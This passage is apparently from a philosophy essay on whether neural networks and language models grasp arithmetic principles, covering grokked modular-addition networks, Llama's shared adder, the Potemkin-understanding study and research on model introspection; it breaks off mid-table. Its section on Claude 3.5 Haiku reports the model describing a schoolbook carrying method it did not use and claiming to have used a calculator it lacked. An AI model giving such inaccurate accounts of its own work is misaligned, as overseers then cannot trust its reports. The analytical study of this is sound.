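The models were nearly perfect at writing the programs for level 3 but did worse on the calculations for level 2, while the students found the calculations easier than the programs. This fits Queloz and Beckmann's warning about inferring one ability from another.

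One question asked for a network on which Ford-Fulkerson would send flow along exactly six routes. Of the nine students who received it, six described six separate routes from start to finish, and the other three left it blank. None of the models' networks needed six routes. Another asked whether a statement about the greatest common divisor of three numbers was true. It was, but GPT-3.5 gave a counterexample in which both sides came to 2, then described them as different. GPT-4 correctly rejected its counterexamples, but sometimes kept producing new ones until its answer became nonsense. The models also added words such as "usually" to statements that are always true, which made them false.

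These models are now several generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what current models can do. The student sample was also small, and some students may have been tired, so Reid and Vempala warn against concluding that GPT-4 understood the algorithms better than the undergraduates did.

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, treat understanding as the ability to do certain tasks. They sort questions into requests for information, requests for explanation, and questions about how things would be in different circumstances. Their framework covers people, models, and people working with models. De Regt is one of the team, and in November 2025 Middlebrooks, in *Does AI understand what it produces?*, described him as exploring a common measure for humans and AI.

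It matters whether we test our network alone or together with a person. Someone who understands modular addition could use the network to find a missing number or check a proposed sum, so the pair would score better than the network alone. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review article by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, offers a way to keep such cases apart. It treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and sets out options for all three without defending a single account. In our case, the system could be the network alone or the network with its user. The target could be the 12,769 sums or the fact that whole laps make no difference, and the relation could be getting answers right or having Hills's abilities. The network alone gets the sums right, but it doesn't have Hills's abilities with respect to the fact about laps.

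### Could stored answers pass the tests?

Block's machine, which holds a conversation by looking up its next line, suggests an objection to ability accounts. If a large enough store of answers could pass any test, understanding can't consist of passing tests. Sums modulo 113 don't even require a store. A short script could give the reason for any correct sum by filling the right numbers into a template, as in "55 + 71 is 126, which is one lap and 13 more".

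We could reply by varying the questions. The script would be no use if we asked for a missing number or described the sum in terms of clock hands. Storing answers also quickly becomes impractical. A table that checks proposed sums modulo 113 needs an entry for every combination of two numbers and a proposed answer, or about 1.4 million entries. A table covering every modulus up to 1,000 would need about 250 billion. A system that passes varied tests of this kind almost certainly isn't looking up its answers, though it may still be using shortcuts.

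Reid and Vempala defend GPT-4 with a similar reply. Their calculation questions used random numbers, so the model had almost certainly never seen those questions. They add that students also learn facts about algorithms from other people, and that we can judge how useful a representation is without considering where it came from. But random numbers mainly guard against memorized answers at the lowest levels. Many textbooks explain Euclid's method, and a model could reproduce parts of those explanations at level 4, where the scale is supposed to start measuring deeper understanding.

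Another reply is to require more than the right performance. On Wilkenfeld's account, a system must have a representation that it can manipulate, and a list of answers isn't one. Queloz and Beckmann also think we have to look inside the system. A doctor who consults a model about an unusual case can't rely on its 95% score on a benchmark, because the model may have got that score partly through shortcuts that fail for this patient. She needs to know what kind of process produced the diagnosis.

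In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart argues that understanding requires skills instead of abilities, and he applies this account to science done with the help of AI. We can learn and partly control skills, and on his account we must also be responsible for having them. This would exclude the script. It would also exclude the adding network and the calculator, which aren't responsible for anything, but it wouldn't explain what they fail to grasp about addition.

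The objection succeeds against any account that equates understanding with passing a fixed set of tests. It is weaker against the view that varied tests are evidence of understanding, as exams are evidence of what a student has learned.

### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp divides philosophers into explanationists, who think the key to understanding is knowing explanations, and manipulationists, who think it essentially involves an ability to manipulate representations. Kareem Khalifa took the explanationist side, proposing that we can express anything philosophically important about scientific understanding in terms of knowing scientific explanations. His account allows for abilities, and he objected when a critic read it as leaving too little room for them.

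Emily Sullivan accepts that understanding involves abilities, but denies that this makes it a kind of know-how. She distinguishes the abilities through which we come to know things, such as eyesight or weighing evidence, from practical abilities, such as centring clay on a potter's wheel. She argues that every ability on Hills's list is of the first kind. Following an explanation takes the same ability as understanding what someone tells us. Explaining in our own words is a way of answering a question, as we do when we say whether matches caused a fire. Drawing a conclusion from a reason is a judgement, like a detective's judgement that a source is trustworthy. Dealing with similar cases isn't an extra ability, because any real ability still works when circumstances change a little.

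That last step is doubtful. The daughter's knowledge of the fire is reliable, since her father would have told her if a candle had caused it. Yet she can't work out for herself whether new wiring would have saved the house. The abilities a person uses to gain knowledge also differ from the abilities she ends up with. The daughter used her ability to understand sentences, but her father came away from his talk with the fire marshal able to answer questions he couldn't answer before.

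Neither view supports the claim that the network understands. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, the network would have to know that whole laps make no difference, but its rule is too isolated to count as a belief. The dispute matters more for language models. They can give the right explanations, but if understanding is knowledge, we also have to ask whether they know those explanations are true.

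### Do the abilities depend on a grasp they don't explain?

We naturally say that Clara can explain one sum and work out the next because she understands how the sums work. But if her understanding is just the set of abilities, this amounts to saying that she can do these things because she can do them. Hills's list seems open to this problem. To conclude that the answer is 13 because of the lap, Clara must already see how the two are connected, which is what "grasping" was supposed to mean.

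A defender can reply that nothing further needs explaining. Someone who can balance, steer and brake can ride a bicycle, and we don't look for a separate mastery of cycling behind these abilities. Something in her brain explains them, but it need not be a grasp of anything. Wilkenfeld can say a little more, because on his account Clara's abilities come from a representation that she can manipulate. We can then ask why she can manipulate it. Probably it has to be connected to other things she knows, and she has to be able to recall it when it is relevant. These are facts about how her mind is organised, so her understanding involves more than the abilities.

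In *The Mark of Understanding*, Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021) criticise several rival proposals and defend abilities as the proper mark of understanding. The idea suits mathematics, where people sometimes look for new proofs of results they already know but don't feel they understand. The mathematician Frank Bonsall regarded personal understanding as the essential element of a proof, and thought we couldn't have that understanding if part of the argument was hidden in a box.

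On an ability account, whether someone understands a proof depends on what she can do with it. For example, one proof shows that no wrong answer ever ties exactly with the right one in the Fourier algorithm, because the modulus, 113, is prime. Someone who understands this proof can point to the step that needs a prime modulus, and can find a tie when the modulus is 112. We could test a computer program for the same abilities. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017), in *The "artificial mathematician" objection*, considered whether machines could join human mathematicians as fellow inquirers and not only as tools. If abilities are the mark of understanding, the answer depends on what a program can do with proofs, whether or not it has any feeling of insight.

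If abilities are only a sign of understanding, a defender of the adding network can argue that it may grasp its principle but have no means of expressing it, just as a completely paralysed mathematician still understands her theorems though she can't show it. But the mathematician could explain her theorems as soon as we gave her a device that let her communicate, whereas the network would need a great deal of further training to explain anything, even if we gave it tokens for "because" and "lap".

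## Transfer to new tasks and reliable use

Hills's list of abilities includes handling similar cases, but another sum modulo 113 counts as one. Someone who understands a principle can often use it in a task that looks quite different. Clara, who counts laps round a circle, can work out which month comes 20 months after October, because 20 months are one lap of 12 and 8 more. Rita, who follows the Fourier recipe from a card, can't, because her card covers only sums modulo 113. Perhaps this flexibility distinguishes someone who understands a principle from a mere executor.

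### Moving parts from one network to another

The adding network accepts only two numbers to add, so it can't attempt a different task, but researchers can move its parts into a new network and see whether they help. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, using one-layer transformers that had learned addition, subtraction or multiplication modulo 97. They normally trained each network on 30% of the possible pairs and averaged the results over three random starting points.

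Once a network had grokked one operation, the team copied one part of it into a new network, either the embedding, which turns each number into a list of values, or the layer that combines the two numbers. They froze the copied part so that training couldn't change it, then trained the rest on another operation.

Embeddings from addition sped up the learning of subtraction, and vice versa. Transferring embeddings between multiplication and either of these tasks hindered learning in both directions. But when training data was scarce, transferring the combining layer between addition and multiplication sped up learning, whichever task came first.

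This makes sense because multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime amounts to adding their places in a circular list. Modulo 7, multiplying by 3 repeatedly gives 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1 and then 3 again. In this list 2 is second and 6 is third, and their product, 5, is fifth. One adding layer could handle both addition and multiplication if the embedding ordered the numbers differently for each.

The subtraction results are harder to interpret. A layer frozen after learning addition made subtraction difficult to learn, and Furuta's team suggested that the two operations use significantly different algorithms. But subtraction was also difficult to learn with a layer frozen after learning subtraction, so the freezing may have caused the difficulty. Among more complicated formulas, parts from elementary arithmetic helped with linear expressions, such as 2*a* − *b*, but rarely with higher powers.

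These experiments show that what a network learns on one task can help with another, but the researchers did the transfer themselves. They chose a part, moved it and trained everything around it for up to 300,000 steps. Engineers do much the same when they use a calculator's adder to build its multiplication.

### Adding numbers of any length

Long addition is flexible in a different way, because one small method works for numbers of any length. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) explain why in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*. Adding one column of digits is addition modulo 10. In 7 + 8, for example, we write down 5 and carry 1. Adding any two whole numbers therefore requires only the sums for a single column and a rule for carrying. Someone who has learned both from examples can add 100-digit numbers.

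Addition can use different carrying rules. In base 3, for example, the digits can be −1, 0 and 1 instead of 0, 1 and 2. Then 1 + 1 is −1 with 1 carried, because 2 = 3 − 1. Dawes and colleagues trained networks to add with different carrying rules and found that the structure of the rule strongly affected how well they learned. With the right rule and input format, even simple networks could generalize far beyond their training examples.

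A network can also learn to carry when adding but fail to apply the skill to longer numbers. In *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024), small transformers that carried correctly got only 10 to 15% of six-digit sums right. One of them reached 94% after a tiny change to its weights, which suggests that it already had most of what it needed.

### One adder for sums, months and hours

A language model trains on many kinds of text, so it might learn to use one mechanism for several tasks without researchers transferring it between them. Studies of how these models do arithmetic have produced two seemingly conflicting descriptions.

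In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic in language models to a small set of neurons, each of which responds to a particular pattern in the inputs. They called this combination a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models neither follow one robust algorithm nor just memorise answers. A model needs many of these neurons together to get an answer right. The mechanism developed gradually during training, whereas accuracy in Nanda's network jumped suddenly.

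In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found something that looks much more like a general adder. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The team had expected it to move round a circle instead, because it represents the months on a circle with 12 positions.

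The team showed this by copying internal states between questions. When they copied the state for "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", whatever the question was. When they copied the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. States for 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both stand for September, so the model had not yet removed the extra 12.

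Most of the adding takes place in 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The model uses them for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%.

These neurons work in groups, and each group tracks the sum on a circle with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 positions. For 18 + 4, the circle with 20 positions leaves 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82 as candidates below 100, and the circle with 50 positions leaves 22 and 72. Only 22 is on both lists. Kantamneni and Tegmark had reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that language models represent ordinary numbers on such circles.

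The two descriptions may largely fit the same neurons. One of Feucht's neurons multiplies two signals. The first is strong when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Alone, the neuron is a narrow heuristic, but with its neighbours it forms part of an adder that works across several tasks. The adder is incomplete. When the team kept only the 28 neurons, the errors that appeared were mostly in sums of two large numbers, so other neurons probably help with those.

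Llama's adder comes closer to transfer than anything in the small networks, since the model uses one mechanism for tasks of different forms. But the model is less reliable at the next step, converting the sum to a position in the cycle. When the number to add was at most one full cycle, it answered 82% of the questions about months correctly, and most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the year. It gave a wrong answer when asked for the month 20 months after October. In 63% of the tests on wrong answers of this kind, the copied state contained the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. The model was also surprisingly bad at explicit sums modulo 7, 12 and 24. Its adder is flexible, but it doesn't reliably apply a principle that Nanda's tiny network always applies, that adding whole cycles leaves the answer unchanged.

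Other models may share a mechanism in a different way. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, tested Gemma4-12B, which handles both text and images, on additions and subtractions that were either typed or shown as pictures. The model's written reasoning was turned off. Within one medium, the internal directions that controlled the answers to additions mostly worked for subtractions too. Reusing the directions between typed problems and pictures recovered only 53% of the effect on the answer, but this rose to 91% after the team rotated and rescaled them. The model seems to arrange numbers in the same way for text and images but along different directions. The Fourier circles recovered only 23% of the effect in this model, compared with 84% in Llama, so a shared representation of numbers need not be Fourier-based.

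### Changing the symbols

If a model has learned addition itself, we might expect it to keep adding correctly when the digits look different. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested this on 12 models with whole numbers of up to 20 digits. They replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, so that 7 might become Y, using ten different codes. Every problem still had the same answer once decoded. The substitution test for induction heads instead changes the items themselves, and no correct method of adding could pass it.

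The models got between 73.8% and 99.8% of the sums right with ordinary digits, but none got more than about 7.5% right with the new symbols. Some smaller models also got *A* + *B* right but *B* + *A* wrong in about a fifth of pairs. Giving the models explicit rules for adding lowered their accuracy by 29%, and asking them to explain before answering made little difference. Extra training on sums improved their results with digits, but usually not with symbols. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, carried over somewhat better.

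Yan and colleagues concluded that the models rely on patterns in familiar digits. The earlier *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) reached a similar conclusion after training a Llama model on sums written in letters. The results show that what the models had learned was tied to ordinary numerals. They are weaker evidence that the models lacked a general method of adding, because the test also requires translating into and out of a new code. Clara would probably do badly if she had to answer immediately in symbols she had just seen, but with a pencil she could write out the code, convert the numbers, add them and convert the answer back.

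The models that Yan's team tested are now old, but a more recent test also found errors with ordinary digits. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and to write only the answer. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models made a noticeable number of errors even at 20 digits.

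Two kinds of mistake accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude's and 92.4% of Gemini's. In one, the model added the numbers as if one had shifted sideways by a few places. This mistake seems related to how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5's tokens group digits in threes, and the model did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

The other kind is a "close carry", in which a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and the model doesn't carry. Language models write an answer from left to right, so they have to decide whether a carry is coming before they write the columns that produce it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a shortcut that looks only one column ahead. This is usually enough for two numbers but breaks down when there are more. In 347 + 252, the middle digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer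 depends on the last column. The answer is 599, but 348 + 252 is 600.

Bie and colleagues found that models made close-carry errors roughly independently. About 19% of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, so two 100-digit numbers have about 19 such columns. A model that made a mistake on 1% of them would get about 17% of these sums wrong. A wrong total can therefore come from a method that handles nearly every carry correctly.

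Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. It still made mistakes when it didn't use the program or copied the result wrongly. We can't infer from these error rates how often newer models get long sums wrong, with or without written reasoning. But the rates show that a model's score on an answer-only test depends on more than whether it has a method of adding.

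### Sound circuitry, depth and hold

Queloz and Beckmann propose a concept of understanding for language models that takes this into account. It rests on "sound circuitry", a set of internal parts that would give reliable answers to a kind of task if the model used them properly. The states of these parts must stand for the things that matter to the task, on an interpretation we have independent reason to accept. The relations between the states must roughly match the relations between those things, and not by accident. The parts must also use this match to reach their answers. Soundness comes in degrees and is always relative to a particular task and range of cases.

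In Llama's adder, for example, positions on circles stand for numbers, and combining them corresponds to adding. But it isn't enough for a model to contain such circuitry. The model must also activate it, apply it correctly and let it determine the output. Queloz and Beckmann describe four ways in which a model with sound circuitry can still give wrong answers:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
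|---|---|---|
| Dormancy | The circuitry doesn't become active | Some arithmetic neurons in Llama-3 respond only to a limited range of numbers |
| Misrecruitment | It becomes active but the model applies it wrongly | A navigation model loses its place on a correct map |
| Interference | Less reliable mechanisms outweigh it | A model rejects a valid argument because its premises are absurd |
| Compute bottleneck | The model has too little room to finish the work | A model must answer a hard question at once |

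In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained TaxiGPT, a navigation model, to predict a Manhattan taxi's next turn from its starting point, its destination and the turns so far. Nearly all of the turns it predicted were legal. But its routes sometimes implied physically impossible streets, and its performance dropped sharply when researchers forced the taxi to turn away from its destination three quarters of the time. Vafa's team concluded that the model was far from recovering the real street map.

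Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later examined the model's internal states and recovered an accurate map. They traced the errors to the mechanism that marks the taxi's position on it. When the destination was twice as far away as in training, or the taxi had to make detours, this mechanism marked the position too weakly. Noise then built up until a wrong intersection could become active, and the model made an illegal turn.

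The map example illustrates why failure doesn't show that knowledge is missing, though it comes from Queloz and Beckmann's own research, so independent confirmation would help. A map is a collection of connected facts, not a principle, but a principle could be present and misapplied in the same way. The small transformers that carried correctly but failed on six-digit sums may be a case of this.

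Queloz and Beckmann use "depth" for how accurate and general a model's circuitry is, and "hold" for how reliably the model applies that circuitry correctly and lets it determine the output. A test score combines the two. A system that can add only numbers below 71, but always does so correctly, gets 5,041 (71 × 71) of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 right. A system that can add any numbers, but whose adder controls only half of its answers, also scores about 50%. If the second system's failures were random, we could tell the two apart by asking the same questions again. If its adder never became active for certain numbers, the answers alone might not be enough to distinguish them.

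A system with shallow circuitry needs to learn more, while a system with a weak hold needs to make better use of what it has learned. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment by Venhoff and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's written work consists of a small set of moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking. The base model, which lacked the extra training in reasoning, already had internal patterns for these moves. A simple program that chose the next move and nudged the base model towards it closed most of the gap between the two models.

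### Two mistaken inferences

A model may use different circuits for the same task in different cases. So if researchers find a sound circuit that does the task in some cases but is idle in others, they can't conclude from this alone that the model doesn't understand what it is doing where the circuit is idle. Queloz and Beckmann call this inference the localisation fallacy, because it assumes that the model's understanding must be in one place.

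In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a circuit, a small set of connections that could do a task alone. They found several circuits with little overlap, so finding one circuit idle is weak evidence that a model has no sound way of doing the task. The result doesn't prove that GPT-2 normally uses all of these circuits, since one that works when researchers switch off the rest of the model may do little when everything is on.

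The other mistake, the heuristic exclusion fallacy, is to conclude that no sound circuitry produced a model's answer because the answer depends partly on a crude shortcut. In a language model, a shortcut may be one part of a sound method. One of Llama's groups of neurons doesn't distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, because all four leave the same remainder when divided by five, but other groups rule out the wrong answers. Claude adds 36 and 59 in a similar way, by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit. With people, a shortcut is often better evidence of poor understanding. If a pupil adds whenever a word problem contains "more", her teacher has good reason to doubt that she understands the problems.

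A model can also have only a shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did so reliably, but it relied on which actors the reviews mentioned, and replacing one name with another often reversed the classification. To tell this case from Llama's adder, we need to know whether other parts of the model supply what the shortcut leaves out.

Even then, sound circuitry need not implement a principle. A model could give reliable answers by combining hundreds of shortcuts that each cover a small region. But we would need a separate argument for each region to prove the answers right, whereas one argument covers every sum in the Fourier circuit. Llama's groups of neurons come closer to the Fourier circuit in this respect, since they all track the same sum and differ only in the size of the circle.

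### Can we grasp a principle that doesn't guide us?

A critic can object that "depth without hold", where a system contains a principle but doesn't follow it, isn't understanding at all. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that language models explain well but execute unreliably, and are therefore pattern-completion engines rather than reasoners. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) supports the objection with a different failure, citing work on visual puzzles in which models that gave the right final answer often failed the intermediate steps.

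One of Queloz and Beckmann's examples helps the critic. Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, which it did correctly. They then asked it to complete a poem in that scheme whose first line ended in "out", and it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered no. If a pupil did this every time, we would doubt that she understood what she was saying about rhyme.

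But people also fail to follow principles that they understand. A tired accountant may forget to carry a digit, and we don't conclude that she never understood carrying, because she will see the mistake if someone points it out and she makes fewer mistakes when she has time to check. By the same standard, one wrong answer from a model is weak evidence that it doesn't understand the principle, especially if it had to answer at once. A model that kept making the same mistake with time to work and a chance to check would be more like the pupil.

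Queloz and Beckmann accept part of the objection, because on their definition a model understands what it is doing in a particular case only if sound circuitry controls its output in that case. So when TaxiGPT makes an illegal turn, it doesn't understand what it is doing, even though it has an accurate map. They disagree with the critic only about what the mistake shows about other cases. They are right about that, because an accurate map can still guide the taxi correctly whenever the model keeps track of its position. But if a map or principle never guided the model under any reasonable conditions, we would have no reason to say the model had grasped it.

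Reliability doesn't distinguish the adding network from the calculator, because the Fourier circuit controls the network's answer to every sum, just as the adder controls the calculator's. Queloz and Beckmann want a concept of understanding that tells people when to trust a model's answers, and a calculator's sums deserve as much trust as anything. By that standard, both would count as understanding the sums they do.

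Transfer separates some systems from others, but it doesn't help the case for the network that adds modulo 113. Someone who uses a calculator to find the month 20 months after October has to see that the question is a sum, convert October to 10, key in 10 + 20, subtract 24 from the result and convert 6 to June. The calculator does only the adding. Llama also does the conversions, although it often goes wrong when it has to subtract whole years. The network cannot recognise a sum in another form, so it fails the transfer condition, as the calculator does.

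## Whether a system must have access to its own method

Someone who works out that 20 months after October is June can usually say how she did it, and she can adapt the method to hours. The adding network and the pocket calculator can't do either, and perhaps this is why they seem only to execute a procedure. On this proposal, a system grasps a principle only if it has access to the method it uses to apply that principle.

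A system can have access to its method in several senses. It may be able to put the rule into words, as in "when a column adds up to ten or more, carry the one". It may be able to say truthfully how it got a particular answer. Or it may be able to change the method when there is a reason to, such as carrying at 60 instead of 10 when adding minutes.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A pupil might recite the rule for carrying, then add by counting on her fingers and admit it. Another might be unable to state the rule but see, when she adds 1 hour 30 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, that 75 minutes make one more hour and 15 minutes.

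The adding network has none of these abilities, so we can't use it to learn which of them are necessary for understanding. Language models are more useful for this because they can describe what they do, and researchers can check the descriptions.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by one method but describes a different one (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each respond to something recognisable, and traced which features activated which as the model produced an answer. To see what each feature does during addition, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

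The model adds 36 and 59 along two pathways at once. One approximates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway uses only the last digits and a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the pathways give the right answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

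The team then asked the model for the same sum in a conversation and, after it answered, asked how it got the result. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add the last digits to get 15, carry the 1 and include it when adding the tens. When the team traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The model's description is partly right, since it does combine the 6 and the 9. But in the traced pathways no 1 is carried to the tens column, and the size of the answer comes from the rough estimate.

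Lindsey's team attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right, and nothing in that process required its method to match its explanation.

The reply fails only as a report of how the system got the answer. "How did you get that?" can also be a request to show why the answer is right, and the reply does that well. Taken that way, it would count as explaining in one's own words, one of the abilities Hills lists.

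Some of the model's reports are true. In another example, it needed the square root of 0.64, and tracing showed that it worked from the square root of 64, as it had written. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and it seems to have guessed. These are single cases from a model that is now old, and the tracing is approximate. Still, the true report and the false ones read equally well, so we can't tell them apart by wording alone.

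### Explaining a rule without following it

A model can also explain a principle correctly and then fail to apply it. GPT-4o, as we saw, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft". In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) measured how often such failures happen.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that a few exam questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and someone who can define a haiku can normally recognise one. If a language model can go wrong in ways that no person does, it might pass the exam and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the fake village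 fronts that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The team then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could use it:

| Task | Example | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
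|---|---|---|
| Classify | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme (a near rhyme)? | About 28%, where guessing would give 50% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which certain players have a dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 40% |

The paper gives the first figure as 0.55, because it doubles the error rate on yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 1.

A model might do badly because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, or because it has no settled idea. To find out which, the team asked each model to produce an example or non-example of a concept, then showed it the result in a separate conversation and asked whether it was an example of the concept. A score of 0 means the model always agreed with itself, and 1 means it agreed with itself no more often than chance. The average was 0.22, with OpenAI's o3-mini scoring 0.03 and GPT-4o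 scoring 0.64.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparable figures for people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing. But some of the classification questions used posts that behavioural scientists had labelled for psychological biases, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it) might disagree with the experts about whether a particular post shows it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

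### Cross-capacity integration

In people, abilities such as carrying out a task, explaining it and spotting errors in it tend to go together, because the principle someone cites when she explains a task is normally the one that guides her when she does it. Queloz and Beckmann call this expected coordination "cross-capacity integration", and it is missing in both cases. Claude can add and can explain adding, but its explanation has little to do with how it adds.

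They object to calling the rhyme case an illusion of understanding, because GPT-4o explained the scheme and recognised its mistake, and it may have working circuitry for rhyming that it failed to use. They think a model that shows understanding when it explains a task may or may not show it when it does the task, and that we have to check.

That is reasonable advice for deciding when to trust a model, but it is less satisfying as an account of grasping a principle. A rule of rhyme exists to be followed, so someone who can recite it and mark other people's mistakes, but can't produce a rhyme, is missing an important part of it. Claude's addition is a milder case, since its sum was right and the method it described was a correct way to do the sum.

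### Stating a rule learned from examples

Models can sometimes state a rule that nobody gave them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 extra training on 19 mathematical functions, each hidden behind a meaningless name. Each training example was a short piece of code showing one input and its output, such as 19 and 6, and none described the function. When asked afterwards what the function computes, the model could give a definition, in this case "divide by 3 and drop the remainder". It could also work backwards from an output to an input.

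In a similar experiment, the training examples gave only distances between known cities and "City 50337". The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about what people eat there.

Treutlein's team think it unlikely that the model remembered some examples when asked and worked out the function on the spot, because it did worse when they put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them. But the ability was unreliable, and the model failed to learn some functions.

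The adding network also found a general method from examples, but it can use the method only to produce more sums. GPT-3.5 used what it had learned from input-output pairs in tasks of a different form. Its earlier training on ordinary text had already given it the idea of dividing and dropping the remainder, along with words for it, so it only had to recognise which familiar function the examples fitted.

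A model can state a function correctly without reporting the method it uses to compute it. The model might get 6 from 19 by a combination of shortcuts, as Claude does when adding 36 and 59, and still correctly say that the function divides by 3. It would be describing the rule its answers follow, which an outside observer could also work out from the answers.

### Do models know anything special about themselves?

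To count as a report, a model's description of its own method should draw on information inside the model that isn't available to someone who sees only its answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, calls the claim that models can do this the privileged access hypothesis.

The usual test is to train one model to predict its own behaviour and train a different model on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. If the first model does better, it probably has information about itself that the data doesn't contain.

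The results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour better than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran the two-model test on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two language models of similar size. Training made both much better at predicting their own behaviour, but each model predicted the other just as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites a study in which models guessed their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are, no better than they guessed another model's.

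Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) went further in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* and trained models to describe internal features. For example, a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" should be described as "city names". They trained several models, including Llama-3.1-8B itself, to explain Llama-3.1-8B, and another language model scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 on its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. On a harder test, which used Llama's whole internal state instead of single features, Llama scored 50 and Qwen scored 21.

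Access of this kind needed training, since an untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored only 40 on the features. Other models could also gain it. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77, and Li's team found that a model explained the features better the more similar it was to the model it was explaining. The researchers fed each feature directly into the explaining model, so a close relative that encodes information in the same way could interpret it too. The relative's success doesn't show whether the original model knows its own workings.

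Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection. Everything a language model does depends on its internal states, including judging whether a review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. They also require a model to represent its own states as states. In their comparison, an ordinary computer program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

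Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one, models had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal states. A simple classifier that saw only the input text did as well as the models or better, so the task didn't require a model to introspect. In the other, by Lindsey, Claude models sometimes noticed that researchers had tampered with their internal states. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards an odd state without any tampering. Four openly available models often called this tampering as well, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh's team couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude model because only Anthropic has access to it.

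Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to keep track of whether it knows an answer. Lindsey's team found that it tends to decline questions by default, and that features for familiar names suppress this tendency. It declined to say which sport the unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, and answered "basketball" for Michael Jordan. But when the team asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he hadn't written, apparently because his name was familiar. Singh's team point out that people's judgements about their own memory can go wrong in the same way.

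The evidence so far suggests that models can learn some true things about their own workings, especially with training, but it doesn't show that a model normally consults its method when describing it.

### Why grasping might need access

The best-developed argument for an access condition comes from the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), she proposed that children don't just get better at tasks. They also re-encode what they already know in forms that the rest of the mind can use, a process she called representational redescription. It has several levels:

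| Level | What the child can do |
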